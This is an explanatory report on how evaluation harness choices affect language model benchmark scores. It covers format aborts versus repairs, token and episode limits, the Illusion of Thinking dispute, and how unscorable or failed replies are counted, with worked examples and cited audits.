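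| Test | Share played, before → after | Quality, before → after | clemscore, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 27.22% → 78.63% | 39.20 → 49.50 | 10.67 → 38.92 |
| Hidden, familiar games | 47.32% → 82.62% | 28.33 → 49.83 | 13.41 → 41.17 |
| Hidden, unfamiliar games | 35.19% → 33.08% | 10.56 → 23.81 | 3.72 → 7.88 |

On unfamiliar games, the share played fell slightly overall, but in one of them, Chronicle, it fell from 100% to 3.33%. The model had apparently learned the formats of particular games rather than how to follow format instructions in general. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar games came from new versions of Wordle.

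After the last stage of Wordle training, the model followed every format rule in the three public Wordle episodes but solved none of them. Small changes in style could also lower the score sharply. When Li trained the model to prefer whole successful dialogues over failed ones, it began to write introductory sentences before its moves. These broke the format in several games, and the clemscore fell from 43.85 to 12.35.

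### Aborting or repairing

An abort rule measures how often a model can finish a conversation without help. It favours models that follow the required format exactly, and its effect grows with the length of the game. Repairing replies or asking again measures how well a model plays once the harness has dealt with the format, which favours models that play well but make formatting mistakes.

*GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategy games, tries a strict parser on each reply, then a more lenient one. If both fail, it plays a random legal move and records that it did so. Seven of the 12 models never needed a random move, and the other five needed one on at most 0.33% of moves. If the harness instead ended the game whenever both parsers failed, even a 0.33% failure rate would end about 6% of 20-move games, assuming failures are independent. Playing a random move therefore keeps a fair amount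 of data while affecting few moves.

Replacing invalid replies with random moves affects weak models' scores more, because more of their moves are replaced. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested two small models on a new strategy game. When they answered in free text, about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal, and they won no games. When the harness let them choose only from legal moves, they made no invalid moves but still played worse than a program that chose among those moves at random, so their poor play was not just a format problem. Replacing these models' invalid replies with random legal moves might even make them look better than they are.

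The kind of mistake a harness repairs also matters. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the game ends once a model produces more than two invalid replies, and 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally. About 62% of the mistakes were replies the harness couldn't parse, and 38% were illegal moves. A lenient parser could fairly recover some of the unreadable replies, but replacing an illegal move would do part of the task for the model, since playing chess includes choosing legal moves.

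Abort rates can also change sharply with the information the test provides. In a benchmark of Chinese chess, *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), Mistral Large 3 lost 1.1% of its games through invalid or missing moves in the standard setting, but 93.8% when the harness restricted what the model could observe. It could write valid commands in the standard setting, so many of the extra losses probably came from losing track of the position. Qwen 3.7 Max lost 25.5% of its games this way in the standard setting and still won more than most of the other models. An abort rule lowers both models' scores, but only Qwen's results suggest that its score may considerably understate how well it plays.

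When a score is meant to measure strategy or reasoning, re-prompting once is usually better than aborting immediately. The model still has to supply the move itself, and a missing prefix doesn't end the game. The harness should still abort or record a loss when the player breaks a rule of the game itself, such as by using a forbidden word in Taboo.

But re-prompts can hide differences in reliability. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) describes a programming test in which models could correct their mistakes and keep most of the credit. Average scores for different generations of models were less than a point apart, but their success rates on the first attempt at one step ranged from 19% to 75%. A harness that allows re-prompts should also report how often the first reply was valid. clembench already records the number of requests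 and violations in each episode, although clemscore includes neither.

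## Over-long replies and cut-off conversations

Harnesses also limit the length of replies and conversations. Without a limit, a model can repeat itself or pursue a hopeless approach for hours, and every token costs money. But a limit can stop a model that was about to give the correct answer.

### Limits on replies, reasoning, episodes and history

| What the harness limits | What happens at the limit |
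|---|---|
| Tokens in one reply | The text stops, often before the final answer |
| Tokens of hidden reasoning | The model has to answer early, or has no tokens left for an answer |
| Turns, messages, tokens, time or cost of an episode | The conversation stops, and the harness scores whatever is there |
| History shown to the model | Older messages disappear, or the request fails |

A history limit can make a problem unsolvable. Suppose the user reveals the snowball problem in five messages, starting with the question and the rate at which Jay makes snowballs. If the harness gives the model only the last three messages, both are missing from its input. The model may reasonably respond with a request for the rate, but this will look like a failure to retain earlier messages, even though the harness removed them.

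Inspect, the open-source harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can limit an episode's time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, an episode that reaches a limit ends early without an error. The harness still scores it, "nearly always as 'incorrect'". The log records the number of turns and, if a token limit was set, that limit and how much of it the episode used.

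The cap on a single reply is separate from the episode's token limit, so every reply can hit its cap while the episode stays well within its limit. By default, the episode limit counts input as well as output. If each round adds 500 tokens and the harness resends the whole history, the conversation is 5,000 tokens long after ten rounds, but the limit has also counted 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 22,500 resent tokens. Designers can avoid counting resent tokens by limiting only output, which includes hidden reasoning. A simulated user's tokens would probably count too, unless the designer suspends the limit for calls to the model that plays the user.

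Message limits are stricter for models that use tools, because one turn can produce several messages. A limit of 30 messages allows about 15 rounds of plain conversation, but fewer if the model looks things up.

In Inspect, reaching an agent's own limit can end the whole episode or only that agent's work, depending on how the test runs the agent and which version of the harness it uses. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an October 2026 correction for one type of agent, whose limit now ends only that agent's work.

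### How a token cap changes accuracy

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K problems with different caps and changed nothing else:

| Cap on each reply | Replies that hit the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 100% | 2.27% |
| 128 tokens | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 tokens | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 tokens | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The right cap depends on the prompt as well as the model. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same problems, and the model scored 87.5% with a 256-token cap. Only about 11% of its replies hit the cap, presumably because the paper's prompt led to shorter solutions.

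That was with the model's "thinking" mode off. With it on, the model writes out its reasoning before the reply, and both share the cap. At 512 tokens, accuracy was 56.9% with thinking and 93.1% without. Nie and colleagues break down the score with thinking as

accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × b

where F is the share of replies that finish, a is the accuracy of finished replies and b is the accuracy of cut-off ones. At this cap, 37.4% finished and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the rest, 31.8% were correct, because the harness looked for an answer in the unfinished text. This gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. The 99.0% doesn't show what the model would score with unlimited tokens, since the problems it finishes quickly are probably easier.

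Nie and colleagues also conclude that larger models lose more, but model generation explains their results better than size does. At 512 tokens, thinking lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 36 points and a 27-billion-parameter model's by 77. The larger model belongs to a newer generation, Qwen3.5, whose 9-billion-parameter model lost 78 points.

One remedy is to stop the reasoning at a limit and then ask for an answer, with a separate token budget for it. On MATH-500, this added 12.2 points when the reasoning limit was 2,048 tokens and 2.2 points when it was 4,096. To compare limits, *LLM Complexity* (2026) similarly generates up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, cuts the same text at several points and asks for an answer each time, so differences between limits don't come from differences in the reasoning generated.

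Asking a model for an answer after its reasoning is cut off doesn't always help, because half-finished reasoning can mislead it. In *Broken Chains*, a February 2026 study of incomplete reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% with no written reasoning and 17% when it had to answer from reasoning cut to half its usual length. In the same study, Grok kept 80% to 90% accuracy with 30% of its tokens, so cutting reasoning short can affect two models very differently.

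A token cap can therefore determine which model ranks first. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B ranked first with 94.9%. Some leads at the highest cap still came from truncation. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B led on the full set of problems, but Qwen-3 32B led on the problems that all four models finished.

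Even a high token cap can be too low for some tests. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that with a cap of 32,768 tokens, under 1% of replies hit the cap on MATH-500, but up to 11% did on AIME. On AIME, reasoning models hit it most often.

### Solvable questions that look unsolvable

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* tested four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 questions to see how much it could help to send each question to the cheapest model that can answer it. A judge marked each reply from 0 to 2, and a question counted as unsolvable if no model got a 2. By this measure, 17.0% of all questions and 20.5% of those from MMLU were unsolvable.

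The caps were 256 tokens for MMLU and 512 for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They cut off 65% of MMLU replies and 57% of MedQA replies. The cut-off replies usually got a 0 or 1, sometimes even when the model had already identified the correct answer.

Testing four models doesn't protect against this, because they share the same cap, and a question that needs a long explanation can make all four fail. If each model independently failed 20% of the questions it could solve, all four would fail together on only 0.16% (0.2⁴).

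A second scorer looked only for the answer letter. It found none in 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU replies and 5.4% of the largest model's, and the paper attributes most of these failures to truncation. Since 65% of the replies were cut off, most of the cut-off replies must still have contained a letter the scorer could read. The largest model answered 82.1% of MMLU questions correctly according to this scorer and 58.3% according to the judge. The judge's style preferences also contributed to this gap, and the paper didn't repeat the test with higher caps, so it doesn't show how much truncation contributed.

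Smaller models were affected more, perhaps partly because they write more. On programming tasks, the smallest wrote 50% to 65% more tokens than the largest. A shared cap can therefore exaggerate the advantage of a large model that writes shorter replies.

Limits on conversation history had a smaller effect. For each model, about 50 conversations from a collection of real chats didn't fit into the 4,096-token context. The replies came back empty and scored 0, although the models had not attempted an answer.

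The paper recommends setting caps that cut off fewer than 5% of replies and reporting the actual rate. This is a sensible upper limit, because cutting off 5% of replies can directly lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, though a drop of that size can still reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about length limits concerns single replies. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. They found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size and took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

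One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the model had to list every move. Most models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the lists might not fit within the models' output limits. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move:

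| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The limit was 64,000 tokens for most models, so a list for 13 disks could not fit, but one for eight disks would use only 4% of the limit. In an earlier draft, Lawsen assumed that models repeated the whole list at every step, which would have put the limit near the observed collapse. In the corrected version, Lawsen drops this assumption, accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and argues that models chose to stop, quoting one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

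Lawsen also asked models for a program to print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well in a small number of trials, using fewer than 5,000 tokens each. This shows they could produce the method, but writing a familiar program is a different task from carrying out 32,767 moves without an error.

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move came long before the end of the list. With eight disks it came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks at around move 100 of 1,023. Neither a token limit nor a decision to stop early explains a wrong move that soon. However, they removed the tests with more than 12 disks.

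Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together. With a three-person boat, it has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original test counted these cases as failures. The revised paper leaves those cases out and notes that models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

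Later tests had models write less at once. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed with about eight or more disks, but it solved River Crossing cases with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest River Crossing case that has a solution is much smaller, with five pairs and a three-person boat, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

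Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the single-reply test with up to eight disks. No reply reached their 30,000-token limit, but accuracy still collapsed. When two models played one move at a time and saw each new position, they did worse and often got stuck in loops. Each result comes from a single run, but the collapse matches the earlier findings.

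Occasional wrong moves could explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it solves the puzzle with five disks in 73% of attempts (0.99³¹), with eight disks in 8% and with ten disks almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a Hanoi variant with relabelled disks and the algorithm in the prompt. The results fitted a model in which random errors accumulate, which the paper considers a better explanation than a failure of reasoning.

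Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request asked for one move and gave the model only the information needed for that step. The system repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is correct with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing correctly is

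pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99%, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four would give 99%. This shows that a system built from language models can carry out very long solutions, but not that one model could do so in one reply, since the system divided the task into steps and corrected errors.

Together, these tests rule out the 64,000-token limit as the cause of the collapse at eight disks. They also confirm that the largest Hanoi cases and the unsolvable River Crossing cases were unfair. Whether accumulated slips count as a failure of reasoning is still disputed, partly because Shojaee and colleagues count reliable execution as part of reasoning, while Lawsen treats knowing the method as enough.

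### When a limit belongs in the test

Guedes de Souza and Panisson distinguish the ability to answer within a token limit from the ability to answer given enough tokens, and consider both worth measuring. A company that must limit replies to 256 tokens should prefer Llama 3.3 70B for problems like those in GSM8K, even though GPT-OSS 20B does better with more tokens. That company's test should include the limit's effect, but the effect is an artifact if someone publishes the 256-token result as a measure of mathematical ability.

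A real user's patience can also justify a limit, but the limit has to match what the user experiences. The length of the visible reply affects someone who stops reading after a paragraph, while hidden reasoning affects that person only through waiting time and cost. A cap on their combined length reflects neither effect well. Similarly, a ten-turn limit may be realistic for customer service, but it would be unfair in a test whose simulated user needs 12 turns to reveal the task.

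It also matters whether the prompt states the length limit. A model that writes 400 words when the prompt asks for at most 200 has failed to follow an instruction, but if the harness cuts replies off at a limit the prompt doesn't mention, the model was not told to stay under it.

The simplest check is to raise the cap on reply length and run part of the test again. Verma recommends increasing the cap on a separate sample until almost no replies reach it and the score stops changing. A report should give the cap, the typical and longest reply lengths, the share of replies that hit the cap, and the stopping rules. For reasoning models, it should count reasoning and answer tokens separately where possible.

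Reports on conversations also need to state the limits on the whole episode, whether the partner's tokens count towards them, how the harness shortens the history, and which limit ended each unfinished episode. They should also give truncation rates per episode, separately for each model and dataset, because even a low rate per reply adds up over a conversation.

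## Counting failures as zero, excluding them or trying again

When a model refuses, breaks the format or runs out of tokens, the harness has no answer to score. It can count the item as zero, exclude it from the denominator, or rerun it until the model gives an answer. This choice can change which of two models ranks first.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems like the one about Jay's snowballs:

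| | Right | Wrong | Unscorable | Score with unscorable as zero | Score with unscorable excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60/100 = 60% | 60/90 = 66.7% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50/100 = 50% | 50/60 = 83.3% |

Model A leads by 10 points with zeros, and model B leads by almost 17 with exclusion. The first score is how often someone who sends a problem gets a correct answer back. The second is how often a readable answer is correct. (clemscore, the dialogue-game score described earlier, reports the two parts separately before multiplying them.)

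Researchers often want to know something else, namely how many of the 100 problems the model could have solved if every reply had been scorable. As with refusals, the data alone give only a range, from every missing reply being wrong to every one being right:

- Model A could have solved between 60 and 70 problems.
- Model B could have solved between 50 and 90.

The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these results which model is better at the problems. Reading the unscorable replies can narrow the ranges. If a person finds a clear correct answer in 15 of model B's 40 unscorable replies and a clear wrong one in 10, its range shrinks to between 65 and 80. These ranges cover only the uncertainty from unscorable replies, and testing just 100 problems adds more.

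### When exclusion gives the right answer

Let *v* be the share of replies that the harness can score, *a* the accuracy among them, and *u* the accuracy that the unscorable replies would have had. The model's accuracy on all the problems would then be

va + (1 − v)u

Excluding failures gives a score of *a*, which is too high by (1 − v)(a − u). The score is unbiased only if *u* equals *a*, that is, if the model would have done equally well on the problems it left unanswered. That is plausible if a server fails at random, but much less plausible if the model runs out of tokens on hard problems or refuses when it is unsure.

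Counting failures as zero gives a score of *va*, which is too low by (1 − v)u unless the model would have got every missing problem wrong. For model B, excluding failures gives a more accurate score than counting them as zero if B would have solved more than 41.7% of its missing problems, which is half of its 83.3% score with failures excluded. If both models would have solved the same share of their missing problems, B is better whenever that share is above a third.

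Information about difficulty can improve the estimate. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and model B's results break down like this:

| | Problems | Scorable | Right | Accuracy among scorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Hard | 50 | 15 | 8 | 53.3% |

Exclusion gives 83.3% because three quarters of the scorable replies are to easy problems. Giving the two halves of the test equal weight lowers the estimate to 73.3%. The lower figure is right if the missing replies are typical of their own half, which is a weaker assumption than exclusion's, that they are typical of the whole test.

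### Retrying until a reply parses

Many harnesses simply ask again when they can't parse a reply. Suppose model B's replies are readable 90% of the time on easy problems and 30% of the time on hard ones, as in the table above, and that each retry is independent. Its score then depends on how often the harness retries:

| Rule | Model B's score | Problems still unscorable |
|---|---|---|
| One try, failures count as zero | 50.0% | 40% |
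| Up to three tries, then zero | 64.1% | 17.2% |
| Retry until readable | 73.3% | 0% |

The model hasn't improved, and someone who reads only the last row would not know that 40% of its first replies were unusable. Retrying also takes more model calls, with an average of 2.2 tries per problem under the last rule. If model A's failures are spread evenly, it scores 66.6% with up to three tries and 66.7% with unlimited tries, so it beats B under a limit of three but loses to B without a limit.

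Retrying until a reply parses avoids one bias of excluding failures, because every problem keeps its full weight. But it can introduce another bias if a reply's format is linked to its correctness. Suppose a model solves a problem with a brief answer half the time, and the other half of the time takes a wrong approach and rambles until it hits the token limit. Its true success rate is 50%, but a harness that retries every unreadable reply will eventually record a success every time.

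In a multi-turn test, a harness may respond to an unreadable reply by restarting the whole episode. In a ten-round feedback test, for example, a model might give nine wrong answers and then an unreadable tenth. A restart gives it up to ten more attempts, while a model whose tenth answer was wrong but readable gets none.

Retrying is easiest to defend when the tested model never produced a reply, for example because a server was down. Even then, timeouts may be more common for long replies, so the harness should record how many retries each model needed.

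### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest effects. The audit examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, and ran ten models on them. The same choice about how to handle unscorable replies arises in these tests, although they are not conversations. Seven of the eight benchmarks don't specify the denominator in their documentation.

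One of them, AthenaBench, includes a task in which the model reads about a software flaw and writes a code that describes how serious it is. A program converts the code into a severity from 0 to 10. If *D* is the average distance between the model's severities and the correct ones, the score is

100 × max(0, 1 − D/7.7)

AthenaBench's scorer averaged only the codes it could parse. Berriche and colleagues included the rest and gave each one the maximum distance of 10. This lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points. Gemma 4 31B dropped the most, from 85.4% to 0.0%.

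Part of these drops comes from the size of the penalty. On this scale, an average distance of 7.7 scores zero, so an unreadable reply counted as a distance of 10 scores below zero. A model that scores 85.4% on its readable replies would fall to zero overall once about 74% of its replies were unreadable. If each unreadable reply scored zero instead, the same model would get 22%. A distance of 10 is also larger than almost any real answer could produce. For example, if the correct severity is 7.5, the worst possible answer is off by 7.5. "Counting failures as zero" can therefore mean different things when a test measures the size of errors, so the report has to state the penalty.

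Leaving failures out of one task can also distort an average over several. The audit averages five AthenaBench tasks, and only the severity task leaves failures out. On the other four, which count unreadable replies as wrong, Gemma scored between 1.9% and 8.4%. Its average over all five was 21.0%, and about four fifths of that came from the severity task.

The most extreme case is a task in another benchmark, CTI-Bench, where the model assigns software flaws to standard categories. Only two of Gemma's 1,000 replies were readable, and both were correct. The benchmark's own rule, which excludes unreadable replies, gave Gemma 100.0%, while counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. Some of the unreadable replies were one number repeated over and over.

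Berriche and colleagues then built a harness with repaired prompts, limits and answer extraction, and ran the models again. A few of their results show how the original scores compare:

| Model and task | Unreadable excluded | Unreadable as zero | Repaired harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, flaw categories | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron 70B, questions on software weaknesses | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
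| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B, true or false | 77.8% | 1.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, questions on software weaknesses | 42.9% | 0.6% | 92.3% |
| Primus-Merged 8B, multiple choice | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

The audit lists 19 combinations of model and task in which the two rules give scores more than 5 points apart. In all 19, the score with exclusion is closer to the result from the repaired harness. The gap between that score and the repaired result is within 7 points in 12 combinations and more than 20 points in the other seven.

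This result overstates how well exclusion works. Most of these failures probably came from the original harnesses, so whether a reply was readable revealed little about whether the model knew the answer. Exclusion would do worse when failures come from hard problems. Its scores also gave no sign of when they were badly wrong, since 100% looks the same whether it is based on two replies or a thousand. The comparison shows that a harness with many unreadable replies needs repair, because neither rule can recover Gemma's 70.9% from two answers.

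Counting failures as zero sometimes penalised the models for faults in the tests that were easy to fix. SecEval, another of the benchmarks, limited replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The harness saved the error messages as replies and searched them for the letters A to D. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% through accidental matches, and 81.4% once the limit was raised to 16. In CyberMetric, the prompt asked for answers in the form "ANSWER: X". Gemma copied the X instead of filling in its answer on 404 of 500 questions and scored 4.0%, compared with 95.2% on the repaired harness.

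The extraction rule determines which replies count as failures. RedSage-Bench publishes three scoring rules without naming a main one. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% by exact match, which requires the reply to be only the correct letter. The same replies scored 80.0% by prefix match, which requires only that the reply start with that letter. The model usually gave the letter first and then kept writing.

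With the repaired harness, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The harness changed prompts, limits, extraction and denominators together, so these shifts don't show how much the denominators alone matter. Its designers also chose to count an unreadable answer as wrong but exclude an item if the judge model's service fails. This distinction is sensible because the tested model has no control over the judge.

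### When the choice hardly matters

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the companies' websites and through their APIs, the connections that programs use. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, scores through the API were 3.4 points higher on average.

Their harness extracted an answer from 99.9% of the replies. The websites supplied about half of the replies, so even if all the missing answers had come from them, only about 0.2% of their replies would lack an answer. Counting the missing answers as wrong, right or absent could therefore change the average gap by only about 0.2 points.

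A low overall failure rate doesn't guarantee a low rate for every score. The study has 126 scores, one for each combination of seven systems, nine benchmarks and two ways of reaching each system. If every score were based on the same number of replies and all the failures fell under one score, that score would have a failure rate of nearly 13%. This is very unlikely, but it is a reason to report the failure rate for each score.

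When failures are this rare, misread answers are a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 items, mostly ones that the harness had marked wrong or unreadable in the lowest-scoring runs, and disagreed with the harness on 1.3% of them. The rate among all replies is probably lower, because they looked where mistakes were most likely.

### Excluding episodes because the simulated user made a mistake

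In a conversation, the partner model can also cause a failure. For *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) read 50 conversations from the airline part of τ-bench, in which GPT-4o played the customer. In 11 of them (22%), the customer departed from its instructions by volunteering information or requests, contradicting the instructions, leaving out details or misunderstanding its goal.

With 50 conversations, the true rate could be from about 13% to 35%. Even 13% is large compared with the differences between models. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 46% of the airline tasks and GPT-4o completed 42%, a difference of two conversations.

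Dropping the 11 conversations may be unfair, because Kim and colleagues note that these departures didn't necessarily make the tested model fail, and some may even have helped it. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility directly in *ARGUS*. ARGUS is a simulated user that keeps an explicit list of its remaining goals. A judge checked each conversation for 12 kinds of mistake by the simulated user, such as inventing facts or ending the conversation too early.

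With ARGUS as the simulated user, 33.6% of the tested agent's successes came from conversations in which the user made at least one such mistake. With five other simulated users, the share was between 48.1% and 60.6%. In many of these cases, the user made the task easier by revealing key information early or giving in when the agent struggled. Zheng and colleagues call these "illusory" successes and suggest scoring only conversations in which the user made no mistakes.

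The label "illusory" is too strong for some of these successes. The 12 kinds of mistake include problems with the format of the user's messages, which don't necessarily help the agent, and the agent might have succeeded even without the mistake. The mistakes of τ-bench's standard simulated user also seem to have made some tasks harder and others easier. In retail tasks, the agent succeeded more often with ARGUS than with the standard user, whichever of six language models generated the user's messages. In airline tasks, it succeeded less often with ARGUS for four of the six models.

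The proportion of successes with mistakes also doesn't show how filtering would change the score. That depends on the failures too. Suppose an agent has 100 successes and 100 failures, and the simulated user made a mistake in 55 of the successes:

| Failures with a mistake by the user | Successes kept | Failures kept | Success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 70 | 39% |
| 55 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
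| 80 | 45 | 20 | 69% |

Filtering can lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on a number that a report on successes doesn't include. The same is true of dropping episodes with leaked answers.

Filtering can also favour one tested agent over another, because a simulated user's mistakes partly depend on the agent it is talking to. If the simulated user tends to give in when an agent struggles, the filter will remove more conversations from weak agents than from strong ones. Weak agents may then be scored mostly on easy conversations, while strong ones are scored on a fair mix.

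### Why one study filtered only once

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) faced this problem with the tasks that Laban and Hayashi split into pieces. The paper tests ways to stop a model's early mistakes from misleading it later. In the baseline condition, the model sees the full history. In a "reset" condition, whenever a second model finds a problem in the earlier replies, it replaces the history with a summary of what the user has asked for and which earlier work is correct. Every condition starts from the same saved conversation, and the harness regenerates only the last turn.

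The simulated user sometimes changed the meaning of a piece while rephrasing it, which could make the task impossible. To find these cases, the researchers used GPT-5 to compare the user's messages in each failed baseline conversation with the original question and judge whether the messages contained enough information. If they did not, the researchers removed the task from every condition, which excluded 3 of 23 mathematics problems, 6 of 25 programming tasks and none of the 25 database tasks.

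They could have run this check separately on the failures in each condition, which might seem more thorough. It would have biased the comparison for the following reasons:

1. The check applies only to failures, so it can never remove a success.
2. GPT-5 judges each failure by the user messages saved with it.
3. A baseline conversation has about five of these. After a reset there is only about one, because the summary has replaced the rest.
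4. With less of the user's own wording to read, GPT-5 would more often decide that information was missing.
5. It would therefore remove a larger share of the failures in the reset condition.
6. Each removed failure shrinks the denominator and leaves the successes unchanged, so the reset condition's score would rise more.

Suppose the baseline and reset conditions each solve 10 of 25 tasks. If the check removes 2 baseline failures and 8 reset failures, the baseline scores 10/23, or 43%, and the reset condition scores 10/17, or 59%. The reset would seem to help by about 15 points even though it made no difference.

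A single list avoids this because it removes the same tasks from every condition. It works well here because all conditions use the same user messages, so a distorted message affects them equally. If the simulated user wrote new messages in each run, a task that was broken in the baseline run might be fine in another.

Even the single list slightly favours the baseline. The baseline failed every removed task, so removing them can only raise its score. On the programming tasks, three successes are 12% of the original 25 tasks but 15.8% of the remaining 19. Another condition may have solved some of the removed tasks and would lose those successes. This bias makes the paper's case for its own method more conservative.

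An earlier selection step works in the other direction. The researchers chose tasks that the baseline had failed in most of its previous runs. Those failures were partly bad luck, so a new method is likely to do better on these tasks even if it is no improvement. On the selected database tasks, the reset method beat the baseline by 44 points (48.0% to 4.0%). On all 107 database tasks, it won by about 20 (75.7% to 56.1%). The two tests used different models, and the second ran whole conversations instead of just the last turn, so selection may not explain the entire difference. The paper reports both results and warns about the selection effect.

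A harness could also check the simulated user's messages during the conversation and regenerate a faulty one before the tested model reads it. The mistake then can't affect the model, and the episode stays in the test. The check should use only the simulated user's instructions and the conversation so far, so that it can't favour a particular outcome.

### What to report beside accuracy

A table with a single accuracy figure hides most of these choices. For models A and B, a more informative one might look like this, with invented causes for the unscorable replies:

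| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all 100 problems | 60% | 50% |
| Right, among scorable replies | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Possible range | 60–70% | 50–90% |
| Refusals | 2 | 3 |
| No readable answer | 6 | 7 |
| Cut off at the token limit | 2 | 30 |
| Technical faults | 0 | 0 |
| Retries | 0 | 0 |

Most of model B's missing answers were cut off, so the obvious next step is to raise the token limit and rerun both models.

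For a test with retries, the table should give the first-try and final scores, the retry limit and what triggered the retries. For a test with a simulated user, it should give the share of episodes in which the simulated user made a mistake, separately for successes and failures and for each tested model. If the researchers drop any episodes, they should publish the score with and without them.

Researchers who drop items also need to save a list of them. In the November paper's results for tasks that involve calling software functions, most rows cover only 23 of the 25 tasks, and the researchers can no longer tell which two they left out. A single item can matter a lot in a small test. The programming test has 19 tasks, so each is worth about 5 points. Three methods produced a score for only 18 of them, and the researchers counted the missing one as a failure.

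Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish the denominator rule, the rate of invalid replies, and the exact prompt, settings and extraction code. They also recommend saving the raw replies so that anyone who disagrees with the rule can apply a different one.
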